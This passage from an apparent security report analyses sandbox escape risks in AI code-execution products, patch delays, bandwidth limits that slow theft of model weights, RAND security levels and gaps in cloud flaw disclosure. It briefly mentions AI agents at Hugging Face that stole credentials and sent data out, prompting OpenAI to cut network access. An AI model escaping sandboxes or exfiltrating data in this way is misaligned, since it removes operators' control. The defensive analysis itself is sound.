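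One route in Arrakis's count matters for the host. The default Arrakis guest had nested virtualization on, and an ordinary program in the guest could use it. Six weeks later, Kim disclosed Januscape, which requires nested virtualization and root in the guest. The study's microVM workloads ran as root by default, so an Arrakis host with an unpatched kernel would probably have met both conditions.

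Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, and this one setting blocks four of the seven extra restrictions in the study. Another choice in its code blocks a fifth. An operator would have to change Daytona's source code to add any of the five.

### Patch delay in the study

The makers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, so their measured delay was about zero. According to the study, this is weak evidence of how fast they work, because the count starts at publication and they had agreed to keep each flaw secret until the fix was ready. gVisor's developers fixed four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws received CVE numbers, so users who installed each release had the fixes long before they could have read about the flaws.

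The products built on these engines had the longer delays. Arrakis had stayed on the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days while 12 newer releases came out. The self-hosted edition of E2B had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days.

These figures measure the age of a version, not how long a known flaw went unfixed. Arrakis had gone at least 90 days without a fix for one serious flaw and at least seven days without a fix for another. E2B's default version had gone at least 44 days without the fix for CVE-2026-5747, a possible escape from Firecracker. Copy Fail was disclosed during that period, and E2B said in its defence that an attacker would also need a Firecracker escape. E2B may have meant its hosted service, whose Firecracker version is not public.

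A product with strong isolation can therefore receive fixes more slowly than one with weak isolation. Daytona's default installation included every fix for runc from the previous 24 months, because it gets runc through Docker's regular updates. An operator who chooses a microVM product should ask how quickly it adopts new versions of its engine.

The record of past flaws is harder to interpret. libkrun has no published flaws, but the study does not treat this as a sign of safety because it found no public fuzzing or academic research on libkrun. Of the five engines, only gVisor had a continuous public fuzzing programme. Cloud Hypervisor had a test for a component in which an outside reviewer later found a serious flaw by hand, but its public process only checked that the test compiled and did not run it.

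The study's main limit for AI clouds is that its threat model assumes one operator running untrusted code on its own machines, and excludes attacks by one customer on another. It also excludes side channels and attacks on the management software. The researchers tested one server, ran no exploits and did not examine GPU drivers.

Counting flaws by engine also misses part of the risk. PwnEscape lets an attacker escape from a Firecracker guest, but it would not appear in Firecracker's total because the fault is in the host's kernel. The study counted about 3,500 Linux kernel flaws over the same 24 months, compared with 11 in all five engines combined. A guest probably cannot reach most of those kernel flaws, but the study did not sort them by whether it could.

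### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data is meant for cases where an intruder has already reached the weights. It makes copying them slow enough for the operator to notice and stop the theft. The copying time is the model's size in bits divided by the permitted rate in bits per second.

For example, a model with one trillion parameters (weights) at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

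The benefit depends on how quickly the operator detects the theft. At Hugging Face, about 58 hours passed between the first theft of credentials and the agents' last recorded action. In that time, an intruder limited to one megabit per second could copy about 26 gigabytes, under 3% of the trillion-parameter model. At 10 gigabits per second, the intruder could copy the whole model more than 250 times. Smaller models get less protection, since a 140-gigabyte model would take only 13 days to copy at the lower rate.

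Compressing the weights to half a byte each instead of one loses some of the model's quality but halves the time needed to steal the model, to about 46 days. Using several routes at once can shorten it much more. If the limit applies to each machine separately and the intruder controls 100, the theft takes about 22 hours, or 11 with compression. The operator therefore has to limit the total data leaving the protected area, including traffic to backups and other internal networks. Even then, someone could still carry out a disk.

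A strict limit is easier to apply to a training cluster than to a public service. One megabit per second is 125,000 characters a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, at four characters per token, that is enough for about 625 simultaneous users, before counting the data that network protocols add. A larger service needs a higher limit, or has to keep the weights on machines that send only short answers to separate public servers.

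When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. OpenAI's temporary network cut-off after the Hugging Face intrusion had a different aim, which was to contain its agents.

Google Cloud advises operators to block outgoing traffic by default and to put a perimeter around storage, so that even someone with stolen credentials cannot take data out. It offers no measurements of how well this works against real intruders. The list of permitted destinations has to be very short, because the agents at Hugging Face sent stolen data through ordinary public websites.

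### RAND's security levels

Rate limits protect weights because weights are large, but they do little for training code or research notes. Ten megabytes of source code takes 80 seconds to copy at one megabit per second.

RAND treats the two kinds of asset separately. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels for weights and matched each to the attacker it should stop.

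| Weight security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading hacking organisations, including state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same scale to techniques and know-how. They write that a developer first needs a suitable level of protection for the weights and then has to add further measures. A developer might choose different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques, if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

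Weights are easier to protect than techniques because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers, while techniques also exist in documents, messages and employees' memories. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered spying through people highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. Hardening a host therefore protects against only some of what a determined competitor might try. Protecting techniques at the two highest security levels may require government help with measures such as staff vetting and shielded buildings.

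The scale describes what protection would require, but not which level a developer should choose, and a label such as "level 3" is not evidence that the protection works. The criminals who scanned for open Ray clusters fit level 2. A cloud provider's executive, as in Habryka's argument about Anthropic, is harder to place because that person counts as an insider but may control the hardware.

AI may also be changing what each kind of attacker can do. If cheap searches like the one that found PwnEscape become routine, protection that was enough for level 2 or 3 in 2024 may no longer be enough.

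### Flaws that cloud providers do not report

Counts of incidents and flaws depend on what companies disclose. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a policy brief from the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, finds that cloud providers do not fully disclose flaws they can fix without customer action. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would assign CVE numbers to such flaws, but only to critical ones, and the providers themselves judge which flaws qualify.

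A flaw without a CVE number cannot enter CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, even if criminals are using it. This makes it harder for US agencies to warn the public. In March 2026 the catalogue had 1,551 entries, while the main US vulnerability database had 339,010. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody has exploited it.

The gap probably biases the cases towards flaws that users have to patch themselves. The makers of Linux, NVIDIA's toolkit and Langflow have to announce flaws because users need to install the fixes, while a cloud provider can repair its own management system without telling anyone. The weaknesses at Hugging Face and Replicate in 2024 were in systems the providers could repair themselves, and Wiz's research helped make them public. Security companies that publish such research also sell products, so they may favour dramatic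 cases.

According to the Atlantic Council, Google's reward programme for cloud flaws paid outside researchers $3,574,399 in a year, but no rule requires such programmes to publish their findings, so flaws can stay hidden. There is also no system for checking whether several providers have the same flaw. Vercel reportedly did this checking itself for PwnEscape.

Public vulnerability databases can also be incomplete, and late records can change their totals considerably. In early 2025, NIST said that submissions had risen 32% in 2024 and that its backlog was still growing. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, the count for a sample of Linux kernel flaws from May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 between two searches six weeks apart.

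The US government also dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated such failures, in early 2025. The board had recommended that cloud providers disclose more after intruders broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online service in 2023.

Poor disclosure affects the evidence for some defences more than others. Researchers can find an open Ray cluster by scanning the internet, so the danger of open interfaces is well documented. An attack by one tenant on another inside a large cloud may be visible only to the provider, so the lack of known victims is weaker evidence against the need for separate kernels and single-tenant hosts than it seems. The Atlantic Council says that newer AI cloud companies may lack the established security programmes of the largest providers, so some of them may not detect such an attack.
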